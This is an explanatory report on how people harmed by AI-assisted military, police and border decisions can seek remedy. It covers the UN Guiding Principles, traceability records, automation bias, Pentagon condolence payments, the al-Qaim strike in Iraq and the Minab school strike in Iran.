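# Remedy for people harmed by AI-assisted state decisions

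## What remedy means and who could owe it

Armies, police forces and border agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to strike, arrest, detain or refuse entry. Much of this software is decision support, which finds, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. Some of the decisions harm people who should never have come under suspicion. Human rights law entitles those people to a remedy, which means whatever repairs a harm: the return of what they lost, money, care, an admission or apology, punishment of those responsible, or changes that prevent a repeat. In practice, what they can get depends on whom they pursue, before which body and with what evidence. Several companies may have contributed to a single decision, and the agency that made it may keep its reasons secret.

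In an invented case, a developer trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it through a cloud host, the company whose computers run it. An integrator, a firm that assembles other companies' products into a working system, uses the model in a program that reads travel and phone records and gives each traveller a risk score. A border agency buys the program and connects it to its own database, where a clerk once merged the files of two women with the same name. One is Nadia, a pharmacist, and the other has a brother in an armed group. When Nadia books a flight, the program scores her 91 out of 100 and writes a short summary that mentions the other woman's brother. An analyst with forty more summaries to read that shift forwards it, and an official approves her detention. Nadia spends nine days in a cell and loses her job. She still cannot board a plane because the score remains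 in her file.

Everyone in this AI supply chain, the organisations and people between a model and a decision, has a defence. The developer never saw Nadia's data, and the integrator did not merge the files. The agency bought a product it believed was accurate. The analyst did not make the decision, and the official approved what a trained analyst had put forward. All of these defences can be true even though Nadia lost nine days and a job.

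### What would repair the harm

The standard account of remedy where companies are involved is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. They cover the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy. "Remedy" here means both the process of putting a harm right and the result.

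The Principles set criteria for complaint procedures but do not explain "effective remedy" itself, as a 2017 United Nations report pointed out. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, 2024) filled much of that gap with a guide that draws on wider human rights standards and divides remedy into five forms. Restitution puts the person back where she was before the harm, as when the agency separates the two files and deletes Nadia's score. Compensation covers harm that money can measure, such as lost wages or injury to body or mind. Rehabilitation is medical or psychological care, along with legal and social services. Satisfaction, a legal term, includes an apology that accepts the facts, a declaration that restores someone's reputation, and sanctions against those responsible. Guarantees of non-repetition are changes to laws, policies or products, such as fixing how the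 program matches names.

A good remedy usually combines several of these forms, depending on the harm. For example, nobody can make restitution to a family for a death in an airstrike. OHCHR adds that the outcome should be prompt and proportionate to the harm, and that the people affected should have a say in it, since they may want different things. Different parties also control different forms of remedy. The agency can delete Nadia's score, but it probably cannot rewrite the integrator's matching software, and neither can send anyone to prison. A claimant may therefore win money from the state while the faulty product stays unchanged.

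OHCHR uses "reparation" for the substantive result of any remedy process. International law uses the word more narrowly, for remedy that a person or state owes because they broke a legal duty. Amends, or ex gratia payments, are acknowledgments or payments made voluntarily, without admitting any breach. The distinction matters a great deal in security cases because many mistakes are lawful. In many legal systems, police may arrest an innocent person on reasonable suspicion, and an attack that kills civilians can comply with the law of war. Without a breach, victims cannot claim reparation in this narrower sense. They may still receive amends, such as the condolence payments that the United States has made to civilians its forces harmed, but the payer decides whether to pay, whom and how much.

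### Cause, contribute, directly linked

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states that have joined it to provide an effective remedy to anyone whose rights they violate. If the border agency detained Nadia unlawfully, the state owes her reparation, no matter who wrote the software.

Suppliers, the companies that provide a model, data, software or computing, stand on different ground. The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law, as OHCHR acknowledges. They describe what companies should do, and a court will enforce that only where some other law says the same. What a company should do depends on how it was involved:

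- It causes a harm when it brings the harm about on its own. It should stop, and provide or cooperate in remedy.
- It contributes when it acts alongside another party or through one. It should end its own part, use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains, and provide or cooperate in remedy.
- It is directly linked when it did neither, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services. It should use its influence over the party doing the harm, try to gain influence if it has none, and consider leaving if that fails. It may help with remedy, but the Principles do not require it to.

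The duty to remedy extends only to companies that contributed to the harm, because a company answers for its own conduct. A cloud host that owed compensation for everything its customers did would in effect be insuring all of them. This limit looks less fair to Nadia, since the companies with the most money and the best understanding of what went wrong may owe her no remedy.

Much therefore depends on whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it. B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, a paper from OHCHR's project on technology companies, lists product design, promotion, selling and licensing among the activities through which a company can contribute, even when somebody else uses the product to do the harm. On that reading, the integrator contributed to Nadia's detention if it knew that its program confused people with common names and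 sold it without a warning. The developer, which sold a general model and knew nothing of the border agency, seems only linked, though that might change if its engineers had helped the agency tune the scores. The cloud host is harder to classify. If it reads press reports of wrongful detentions and renews the contract, then under the United Nations commentary it should show continuing efforts to reduce the harm and accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences of staying. The commentary does not specify when staying becomes contributing.

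The company is also the first to judge its own responsibility, because Principle 22 applies where companies "identify that they have caused or contributed" to a harm. Companies in an AI supply chain have a strong incentive to find the fault elsewhere. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a study of AI that states and companies buy, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights warned that complex AI supply chains make responsibility ambiguous. It gave the example of Spain's national football league, which the Spanish regulator fined over an alleged failure to assess data protection risks before stadiums introduced biometric identification. The league replied that it was not the one processing the data.

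Courts apply another test. Most countries punish complicity in a crime, and the United Nations commentary describes the prevailing international standard for aiding and abetting as knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. A company can contribute to a harm under the Guiding Principles while falling well short of this standard. Human rights due diligence, a company's continuing work to find, prevent and account for harm linked to its business, may help its defence, although the commentary says companies should not assume it will automatically clear them.

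### Three kinds of route

The United Nations Guiding Principles describe three kinds of grievance mechanism, meaning any established procedure through which a person can complain and seek remedy. The first is the courts, which can order and enforce a remedy and which the Principles place at the core of the system. The Principles also list barriers that keep people out of court, including cost, a shortage of lawyers willing to act, weak rules on collective claims, corporate structures that let a parent company avoid liability, and host countries that deny justice to people who cannot sue in the company's home country either.

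The second kind consists of other state bodies, including ombudsperson offices, national human rights institutions, and the National Contact Points that hear complaints about multinational companies under guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *A guide to National Contact Points (NCPs) for the OECD Guidelines*, from Accountability Tools, explains that companies take part voluntarily and no contact point can compel them to comply. These state bodies are cheaper than courts and often weaker. The state that detained Nadia also runs the complaints office, a further difficulty that the Principles, written about abuse by companies, do not dwell on.

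The third kind of procedure lies outside any single state. Companies run some of these procedures alone, and others jointly with an industry body or with the people affected. They can be quick and reach across borders, and technology companies may be able to repair some harms directly this way, according to B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector*. Under the Principles, such a procedure must not block access to the courts. Regional and international human rights bodies also fall into this category, although states set them up.

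Principle 31 gives eight criteria for judging any procedure outside the courts. The first seven apply to both state and company procedures, and the eighth applies only to procedures that companies help to run.

| Criterion | What it asks for | What it would mean for Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Users trust it, and no party can interfere with its conduct | The integrator's managers cannot steer the inquiry |
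| Accessible | Users know about it and get help with language, cost or fear of reprisal | She can complain from abroad, in her own language |
| Predictable | A known procedure, with rough time limits and possible outcomes | She knows when to expect an answer and whether it could include money |
| Equitable | Fair access to information, advice and expertise | She sees the records behind her score, or an expert reads them for her |
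| Transparent | Parties hear about progress, and the public can judge performance | The body publishes how many complaints led to a correction |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes agree with international human rights | A settlement does not leave her unable to fly |
| A source of continuous learning | Complaints lead to better practice | Ten complaints about merged files lead to a repair |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Users help shape it, and any ruling comes from an independent third party | The company does not judge its own conduct |

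Only one of the eight criteria, rights-compatibility, directly concerns what the claimant receives. A procedure could do well on the other seven and still give Nadia no remedy. The criteria are therefore a fair test of whether a complaint gets a proper hearing, but they are a poor predictor of whether it leads to a remedy.

### What a claimant has to establish

Before any of these bodies can help, the claimant has to put together a case. For a claim that reaches the whole way from the harm to the supplier, she usually has to establish five things:

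1. that an agency made a decision about her;
2. that it used an AI system in doing so;
3. who supplied the system;
4. that the system made a difference to the outcome;
5. that some body will hear the claim.

To seek remedy, people need to know that a state harmed them and that it used an AI system. Someone the police come for knows the first, but someone on a secret watch list may never find out, and a family whose house an aircraft destroyed may not know whose aircraft it was. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights focuses mainly on the second. It found that remedy depends on people learning that a system is in use, and that defence and intelligence bodies deploy AI with little or no transparency. It wants states to notify people before deploying a system and again when it affects their rights. Canada already requires some notice of automated decisions, but such notice suits decisions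 about benefits far better than military targeting.

The supplier's name may appear in a public contract, or it may not be published at all. Even a claimant who knows the name may face trade-secret claims. In June 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called on states to remove barriers to justice such as excessive trade-secret claims, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). A claimant who has everything else needed for a claim may still lack a willing forum, because a court may decline to hear a case about foreign military action or about evidence that the state calls secret.

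Not every claim needs all five. To claim against the agency, Nadia may need only the first and the last, plus proof that the detention was unlawful, because the agency is responsible for its own act however it reached the decision. Amends may require even less. The middle three matter when she wants the supplier to pay or the product repaired.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights also recommends shifting the burden of proof, so that companies and public authorities would have to show that their system did not cause the harm. This would help most with the fourth item, where the other side holds nearly all the evidence. It would do little for someone who cannot show that a system was used at all. An agency might also prefer to lose or settle a case rather than open its files, and a secret system could then keep making the same mistakes while the agency made occasional payments.

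### Automation bias and the human approval

The official's signature also complicates the fourth item, because a person who approved the detention may not have made the decision with the program merely informing it. The main reason for doubt is automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, argues that statistical guesses look more certain on a screen than they are, and that the person using them may see no sign that one is wrong. Nadia's analyst saw a score and a fluent summary, neither of which showed the clerk's mistake.

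The best-known example comes from Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to flag tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often confirming only that the target was male, although they knew some identifications were wrong. One officer described the role as a rubber stamp, according to Human Rights Watch. These accounts come from journalists' interviews, not court findings. If they are accurate, officers approved each strike, but the program largely chose the targets.

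Faster targeting makes the problem worse. British forces tested a prototype called ASGARD during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its backers said it cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that a military that chooses to work at that pace cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

An official's approval of a program's recommendation is occasionally evidence of a real decision. If an informant had named Nadia in the same week, the official might have detained her without any score, and the program would have changed nothing. Comparing the program's error rate with the rate at which officials reject its recommendations can help show whether their approvals are real decisions. Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that officials reject one in a hundred. Out of 1,000 recommendations,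 100 are wrong and officials reject 10, so they approve at least 90 wrong ones. The low rejection rate proves little by itself, since an excellent program would also produce few rejections.

To get figures like these, and to know what happened in a single case, a claimant needs a traceability record, which is a stored account of the system, data and people that contributed to a particular decision. It would show what the analyst saw, how long the official had the file open, and what other evidence was in it. Human Rights Watch wants states to require traceability in every military AI system. Without such a record, Nadia can expect to obtain only the detention order, which names only the official.

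## An admitted death in Iraq and no payment

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was 20 and studying for a diploma in construction in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. On the night of 2 February 2024 he heard noise overhead and stepped outside. A US missile hit a car parked a few metres away and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse at the local hospital, had to identify the remains, and the family spent two days gathering them.

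American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, in reply to a drone attack that had killed three troops at a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to find possible threats. Moore credited Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known machine-learning programme, with helping to identify the targets. According to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, the death in Iraq appears to be the first civilian death that any military has admitted in an AI-assisted strike.

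On 31 December 2024 the US-led coalition acknowledged two civilian deaths without saying whether they had happened in Iraq or Syria. Four weeks later a US Air Force general signed a two-line letter to al-Rawi's elder brother, which offered condolences but did not explain the strike or accept responsibility for it. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) then listed one man killed at al-Qaim and described a decision on a payment as "under consideration".

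When the reporters spoke to Anmar for their March 2026 articles, the family had received no money from the United States. The Iraqi Red Crescent had offered 250,000 dinars (£141) towards repairs to the house. Central Command declined to comment on compensation, and the Pentagon's next annual report, from August 2026, does not mention the al-Qaim payment. Anmar had also wanted recognition and an apology. The letter partly provides what OHCHR calls satisfaction, but an apology in that sense has to include an acknowledgement of the facts.

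Even the letter depended on the military accepting that al-Rawi was a civilian. Most of the local sources Airwars collected said that neither he nor Sattar al-Jughaifi, who died in the same strikes, belonged to an armed group, but one listed both as martyrs of a militia brigade. The Pentagon admitted only one death at al-Qaim, so if al-Jughaifi was also a civilian, his family has received no acknowledgement of his death.

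### "No way of knowing"

The reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI at any point in the targeting. The command then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) gives a fuller version of the second reply, in which the command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of likely civilian harm.

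Both replies can be true, but then the first is little evidence that software wasn't used, because investigators with no record of which targets came from software would find no indication of it either way. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second reply implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and cannot trace the intelligence behind a strike. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's inquiries into civilian deaths and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose the target.

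Keeping such a record would have been consistent with existing Pentagon policy. An instruction issued six weeks before the strike told commands to archive accurate data about their operations as far as practicable and to document the causes of civilian harm. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven's image recognition, has since created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. That disclosure would help a claimant only if it stayed attached to the target through to the strike file.

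The al-Rawi family can establish the first of the five things a claimant usually has to establish, because the United States admits that its strike killed al-Rawi. They cannot establish the second without a traceability record, since nobody can show that the military used an AI system to choose this target. As a result, they cannot establish the third or fourth either.

Even if the family proved that Maven had flagged the target, they would have to find out which company's product was involved that night and show that it was wrong. According to Airwars, Google left the Maven programme after protests by its employees, Palantir replaced it, and officers typically use Maven's results through Palantir's Maven Smart System. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in some conditions, and Airwars names desert terrain like that of western Iraq as one of them. But local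 people told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the neighbourhood, so the software may have correctly found a militia's weapons, and any mistake may have been in judging who was standing nearby. An unnamed American official also said that the aircraft hit a few targets that appeared only as the mission began. People may have found those targets without Maven.

None of this explains why the family was not paid. A voluntary payment does not depend on how the military chose its target, and the United States had already admitted the death, the only fact that mattered for payment.

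### How the Pentagon decides that it harmed a civilian

A civilian harm assessment is a military's internal inquiry into whether its operation killed or injured civilians. In the US system it begins with a report from a source such as a pilot, a journalist, a relative or a post on social media. A small team called a civilian harm assessment cell needs to know roughly when and where the harm happened and why American forces might be responsible. It compares the report with the record of US operations in that area, and if nothing matches, the command can end the inquiry.

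If something does match, people who had no direct part in the event assess it. They draw on planning data, video, intelligence, news reports and sometimes witnesses, and ask whether it is "more likely than not" that the operation killed or injured civilians. The Department of Defense's explanation of this standard favours the person reporting harm. Once there is reason to believe that US forces hurt civilians, the answer is yes unless other information gives greater reason to believe they did not. A commander then approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation. New evidence can reopen a case.

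The standard is lower than in a criminal trial, and the family does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The weakness is that the military holds nearly all the evidence. At al-Qaim the unit involved interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site. It relied on airborne sensors, imagery, intelligence, public reporting and information from the Iraqi foreign ministry. These sources were enough to confirm a death, but they were a poor way to learn how it had affected the family or what the family wanted. Interviews are rare. At a workshop in November 2024, Central Command presented its first interview of a harmed person under the new system as a case study, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025.

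Outside evidence can change the result, though slowly. In 2025 US Africa Command admitted that a strike in Somalia in April 2018 had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged killing. It reopened the case after civil society organisations sent it information.

### Who can pay, and how much

A finding of harm does not entitle anyone to money. The Pentagon describes condolence payments as expressions of sympathy or goodwill, not as compensation for a family's loss. The only legal basis for payments over deaths, injuries or damage from American use of force is section 1213 of the defence authorisation act for 2020. It allowed at most $3 million a year, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which keeps a database on reparations. It originally ran to the end of 2022, but the Pentagon's 2026 casualty report describes it as still available.

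Commanders decide whether to offer a payment under the Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians*, which the under secretary for policy issued in June 2020. They include standard payment levels and divide responsibility between the Pentagon and the regional commands, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, explained at the time. They also tie payment to military advantage. InterAction's *Making Amends for Civilian Harm*, a paper by an alliance of aid organisations, objects that a payment has to be "consistent with mission objectives" and help keep the support of people where US forces operate. The Pentagon gave itself until February 2022 to replace the regulations or make them permanent, but its commanders were still using the interim version in 2026.

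The Foreign Claims Act does not help the al-Rawis, because it bars claims that arise from combat. Congress passed it during the Second World War so that American forces abroad could quickly settle claims for the damage they did and stay on good terms with local people. It lets military claims commissions pay foreigners for road accidents, for example, so the family would have a legal route to compensation if an American truck had hit Abdul-Rahman. Governments have generally treated damage from lawful fighting as a loss that civilians must bear, and Congress did not want to take on liability for every battle. The regulations, reprinted on CustomsMobile, also bar nationals of a country at war with the United States unless the settlement authority finds them friendly, but that exclusion would not have applied to an Iraqi family in 2024.

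The sums have always been small. From 2015 to 2019 the military allocated just under $4.9 million in condolence payments, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. That is less than $1 million a year for wars in several countries. Since then the Pentagon has often reported few payments or none, even where it admitted harm, as Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett note in *From Promise to Peril* (2026), an article by three specialists in redress for civilians. The Pentagon's two latest annual reports contain these decisions on strikes and accidents between 2023 and 2025:

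| Date and place | Killed | Injured | Decision on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, al-Hillah, Iraq | 2 | 1 | Contacted families to offer one; they wanted no further contact |
| February 2024, al-Qaim, Iraq | 1 | 0 | "Under consideration"; no later mention |
| February 2024, weapons range, Syria | 1 | 2 | "Under consideration"; no later mention |
| April 2025, Sanaa, Yemen | 5 | 25 | Not appropriate |
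| April 2025, Ras Isa port, Yemen | 80 | 171 | Not appropriate |
| April 2025, Saada, Yemen | 68 | 47 | Not appropriate |

The figures for Saada come from the table in the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026). The report's text swaps the numbers of dead and injured, but only the table's numbers fit the report's totals.

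Officials gave no reason for refusing payment in Yemen. The regulations may explain it, because a payment in territory that the Houthi movement controls would do little for American relations with local people. That logic looks harsh for the victims at Saada, who were Ethiopian migrants in a detention centre. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) describes Amnesty International research that found the strike killed no combatants there. The $3 million budget is also far too small for strikes on this scale. Shared among the 396 people whom the Pentagon admitted killing or injuring in Yemen, it would give each about $7,600 and leave nothing for anyone else.

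### The reform that was supposed to fix this

The Pentagon had acknowledged many of these weaknesses. In August 2022, after deadly mistakes in Syria and Afghanistan and nine critical studies, it published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions to finish by the end of September 2025, and its eighth objective covered how to respond to people US forces had harmed. The December 2023 instruction turned much of the plan into standing policy. It set up the assessment cells and adopted the "more likely than not" standard across the department.

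The instruction also widened what commanders could offer. Thompson and colleagues list acknowledgements, condolence payments, medical care, repairs to infrastructure, clearance of unexploded weapons and commemorations, which commanders were to choose after consulting the people affected where practicable. The al-Rawis could have used several of these, since their house needed repairs and Anmar told Airwars that their mother had suffered a heart attack after the death. The response was now meant to help people with the direct effects of the harm, whereas the older payment policy had treated money as a tool of counterinsurgency. However, the regulations that control the money did not change.

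In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. It had mostly completed more than half of them by February 2025, but slow hiring, unclear responsibilities and a weak steering committee had delayed the rest. That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed deep cuts, and the Army also wanted to abolish the plan and the instruction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, staff left, and the Army stopped paying for a civilian harm database that was due to open in October 2025. User testing had already shown that the database was unusable in its existing state.

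Officials had only partly completed the response objective before the cuts. They had published guidance for dealing with the public but had not updated the interim payment regulations. The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises the commands, went from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. Across the department, the programme shrank from just under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command had 16 people and told Hegseth's staff that it needed at least nine, but was left with one. That person's office still had 15 Yemen cases open when ProPublica's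 article came out, and the war with Iran, including the strike on a school at Minab, will add many more.

Pentagon officials rejected the central finding. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote in December 2025 that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed a senior official for civilian casualty policy and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official to make the policy work, including by investigating allegations and responding to harm, and left the recommendation unresolved. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, also disputed several findings but sent no new evidence.

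The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Policy officials refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress.

Military commanders were among the programme's defenders. ProPublica found that when Hegseth asked them in early 2025 to choose between three levels of cuts, none chose abolition. Central Command argued that cutting its team would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target. In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size, to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments. In September 2026 a group of allied countries met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war, but the United States, which had co-founded the effort, sent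 no delegation (Allam and Rose, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, 2026).

The cuts alone do not explain what happened to the al-Rawi family. The assessment, the admission and the letter all came before the cuts, when the programme was close to its largest. Even then, the system took almost a year to produce two lines of condolence. The cuts may explain why nobody settled the question of payment afterwards, but the rules had never obliged anyone to do so.

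### What the Dutch and British have paid

Other members of the coalition against Islamic State have handled similar harm differently. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, set off an explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government at first funded rebuilding projects in the town instead of paying the victims individually. In 2026, after an internal investigation, the Dutch defence ministry formally apologised for a strike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier and offered compensation to the victims. Thompson and colleagues describe the Mosul offer and say that recent Dutch reforms include direct apologies, ways for people to report harm and regular publication of assessments.

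The Mosul victims did not have to prove whose aircraft was responsible, which is the hardest part of a claim over an air strike, because the ministry's own investigation had established it. Victims of coalition bombing rarely know, because the coalition treats every civilian death as the result of joint action and its policy is not to say which country's aircraft caused it. The al-Rawis were unusual in knowing from the start, because the United States had announced the raid as its own.

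The United Kingdom has awarded £32 million across more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of about £4,800 each. This programme is far larger than any the Pentagon has reported recently. Thompson and colleagues do not say how much of the total came from settled lawsuits and how much from voluntary payments, and the two require different proof. To win in a British court, a claimant must show that the forces broke a legal duty, for example by mistreating a prisoner. A voluntary payment requires only that officials accept that British forces caused the loss. It therefore resembles proposals to compensate victims without proof of fault, except that officials can refuse to pay.

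British airstrike victims have had much less success. In 2023 Airwars and The Guardian investigated eight strikes in Iraq and Syria that killed at least 32 civilians and that British aircraft may have carried out. Airwars found that the United Kingdom had not publicly compensated any victim of a British airstrike, and that families had no clear way to apply, as Common Dreams reported. In one of the eight strikes, in Mosul in November 2016, a missile killed six-year-old Taiba Younis and left her mother, Enam, unable to walk. The family knew the date, the place and the injuries, but the Ministry of Defence would neither confirm nor deny that the missile was British. The ministry maintained that there was no evidence its strikes in Iraq and Syria had harmed any civilians.

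## The Minab school strike: investigations, courts and claims between states

The families of Minab, a city in southern Iran, have received even less than the al-Rawis. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the city's Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and had phoned parents to come early. One father collected his ten-year-old and offered a lift to two small relatives, who said their own father was on the way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

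Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Iran's football team still wore "168" on its pins at the World Cup in the summer. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave a higher figure in March, at least 175, based on American officials' early accounts. The explosions left many bodies unrecognisable, so doctors needed DNA tests. The prosecutor lists one seven-year-old, Makan Nasiri, as missing, because searchers found only a sweater and a shoe. Airwars counts a name from an official list only when another source confirms it. Nobody disputes that most of the dead were children, but the names would still matter if compensation were paid for each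 death.

### A school that was still a naval base on file

The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. More than a decade before the strike, Iran fenced it off and turned it into a school. Satellite images showed the new walls, a separate entrance, a playground and sports markings. The American target record still listed the site as a naval facility.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on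 people typing in changes. Its automated successor, MARS, is years late.

Other staff had a chance to catch the mistake. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, might also have found the school. CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, said staff cuts had stopped work on the lists of schools, hospitals and other places the military should not hit.

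None of these failures requires AI. A clerk with a paper file could have made the same mistake, much as a clerk merged the two women's files in Nadia's invented case. But many more people were going to rely on this record, and very quickly.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is Palantir's decision-support program for planning strikes. It brings together satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and propose which munitions to use and how much fuel the mission needs. Staff build a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, so work that once took hours or days takes minutes. A commander still decides whether to attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets in the campaign.

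Claude, Anthropic's language model, was used inside this system, but accounts differ on what it did. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a narrow role, in which Claude quickly scanned and summarised relevant documents. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to The Decoder, Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Proposing a building as a target is a much larger contribution than summarising a file about one that staff have already chosen.

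The number of targets matters whichever account is right. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take about 42 people working around the clock for a day. At five minutes each it would take four people, but a check that short is unlikely to find a playground missing from the written record.

### Was AI to blame?

In the first weeks, AI did not seem to have caused the strike. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance. They thought the compound was a "deliberate target" from a list that Central Command had kept for decades, whereas the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that software might have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a listing of Iranian businesses would have turned up the school.

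In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says that officials who knew the investigation's findings described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. In October Bloomberg added that the Pentagon's report lists overreliance on AI among the faults underlying the strike.

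These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The database may have been wrong because people neglected it, and Maven may have carried the error into a strike plan before anyone checked it. Overreliance on AI is also a human failing, known as automation bias, and it could have occurred even if the system worked exactly as its makers said it would. Both explanations call for caution, because "human error" suits the companies that sell the software and "overreliance on AI" may suit a commander who skipped a check.

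Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped its forces sift large amounts of data but that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said only that the investigation continues. Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth was about other uses of AI. In February the company refused to lift its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, as Digital Journal's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026) explains. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and not to private companies. The restrictions did not cover a system in which a commander approves each target, so Anthropic's rules allowed the reported use of Claude in Iran.

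A few records would settle most of the dispute:

- where the Minab target came from, Central Command's old list or a suggestion by Maven;
- what Claude wrote about the site, if it wrote anything, and which documents it had read;
- who saw the alerts about old intelligence, and who dismissed them;
- how long each reviewer had the file open;
- how many of the first day's targets reviewers removed.

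If the site came from the old list and Claude never touched it, AI affected only the pace of the campaign. If Maven moved the site up the ranking and a reviewer with a fluent summary approved it in a minute, AI's part was much larger. Records of how the site was listed, ranked and approved would together form the kind of traceability record that Central Command could not produce for al-Qaim. The Pentagon holds all of them. By September it was also preparing to move its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A future inquiry will have access to Claude's output only if somebody archived it.

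The families would need these records for a claim against a supplier, but not for one against the United States.

### The report that has not come out

Within two weeks, investigators reached the preliminary view that the missiles were American and that their target coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency records, in which the building still belonged to the base. An outside official brought in by Central Command submitted a first draft of the full report in April, and the command has held it since, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent. By comparison, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the operation in less than a month.

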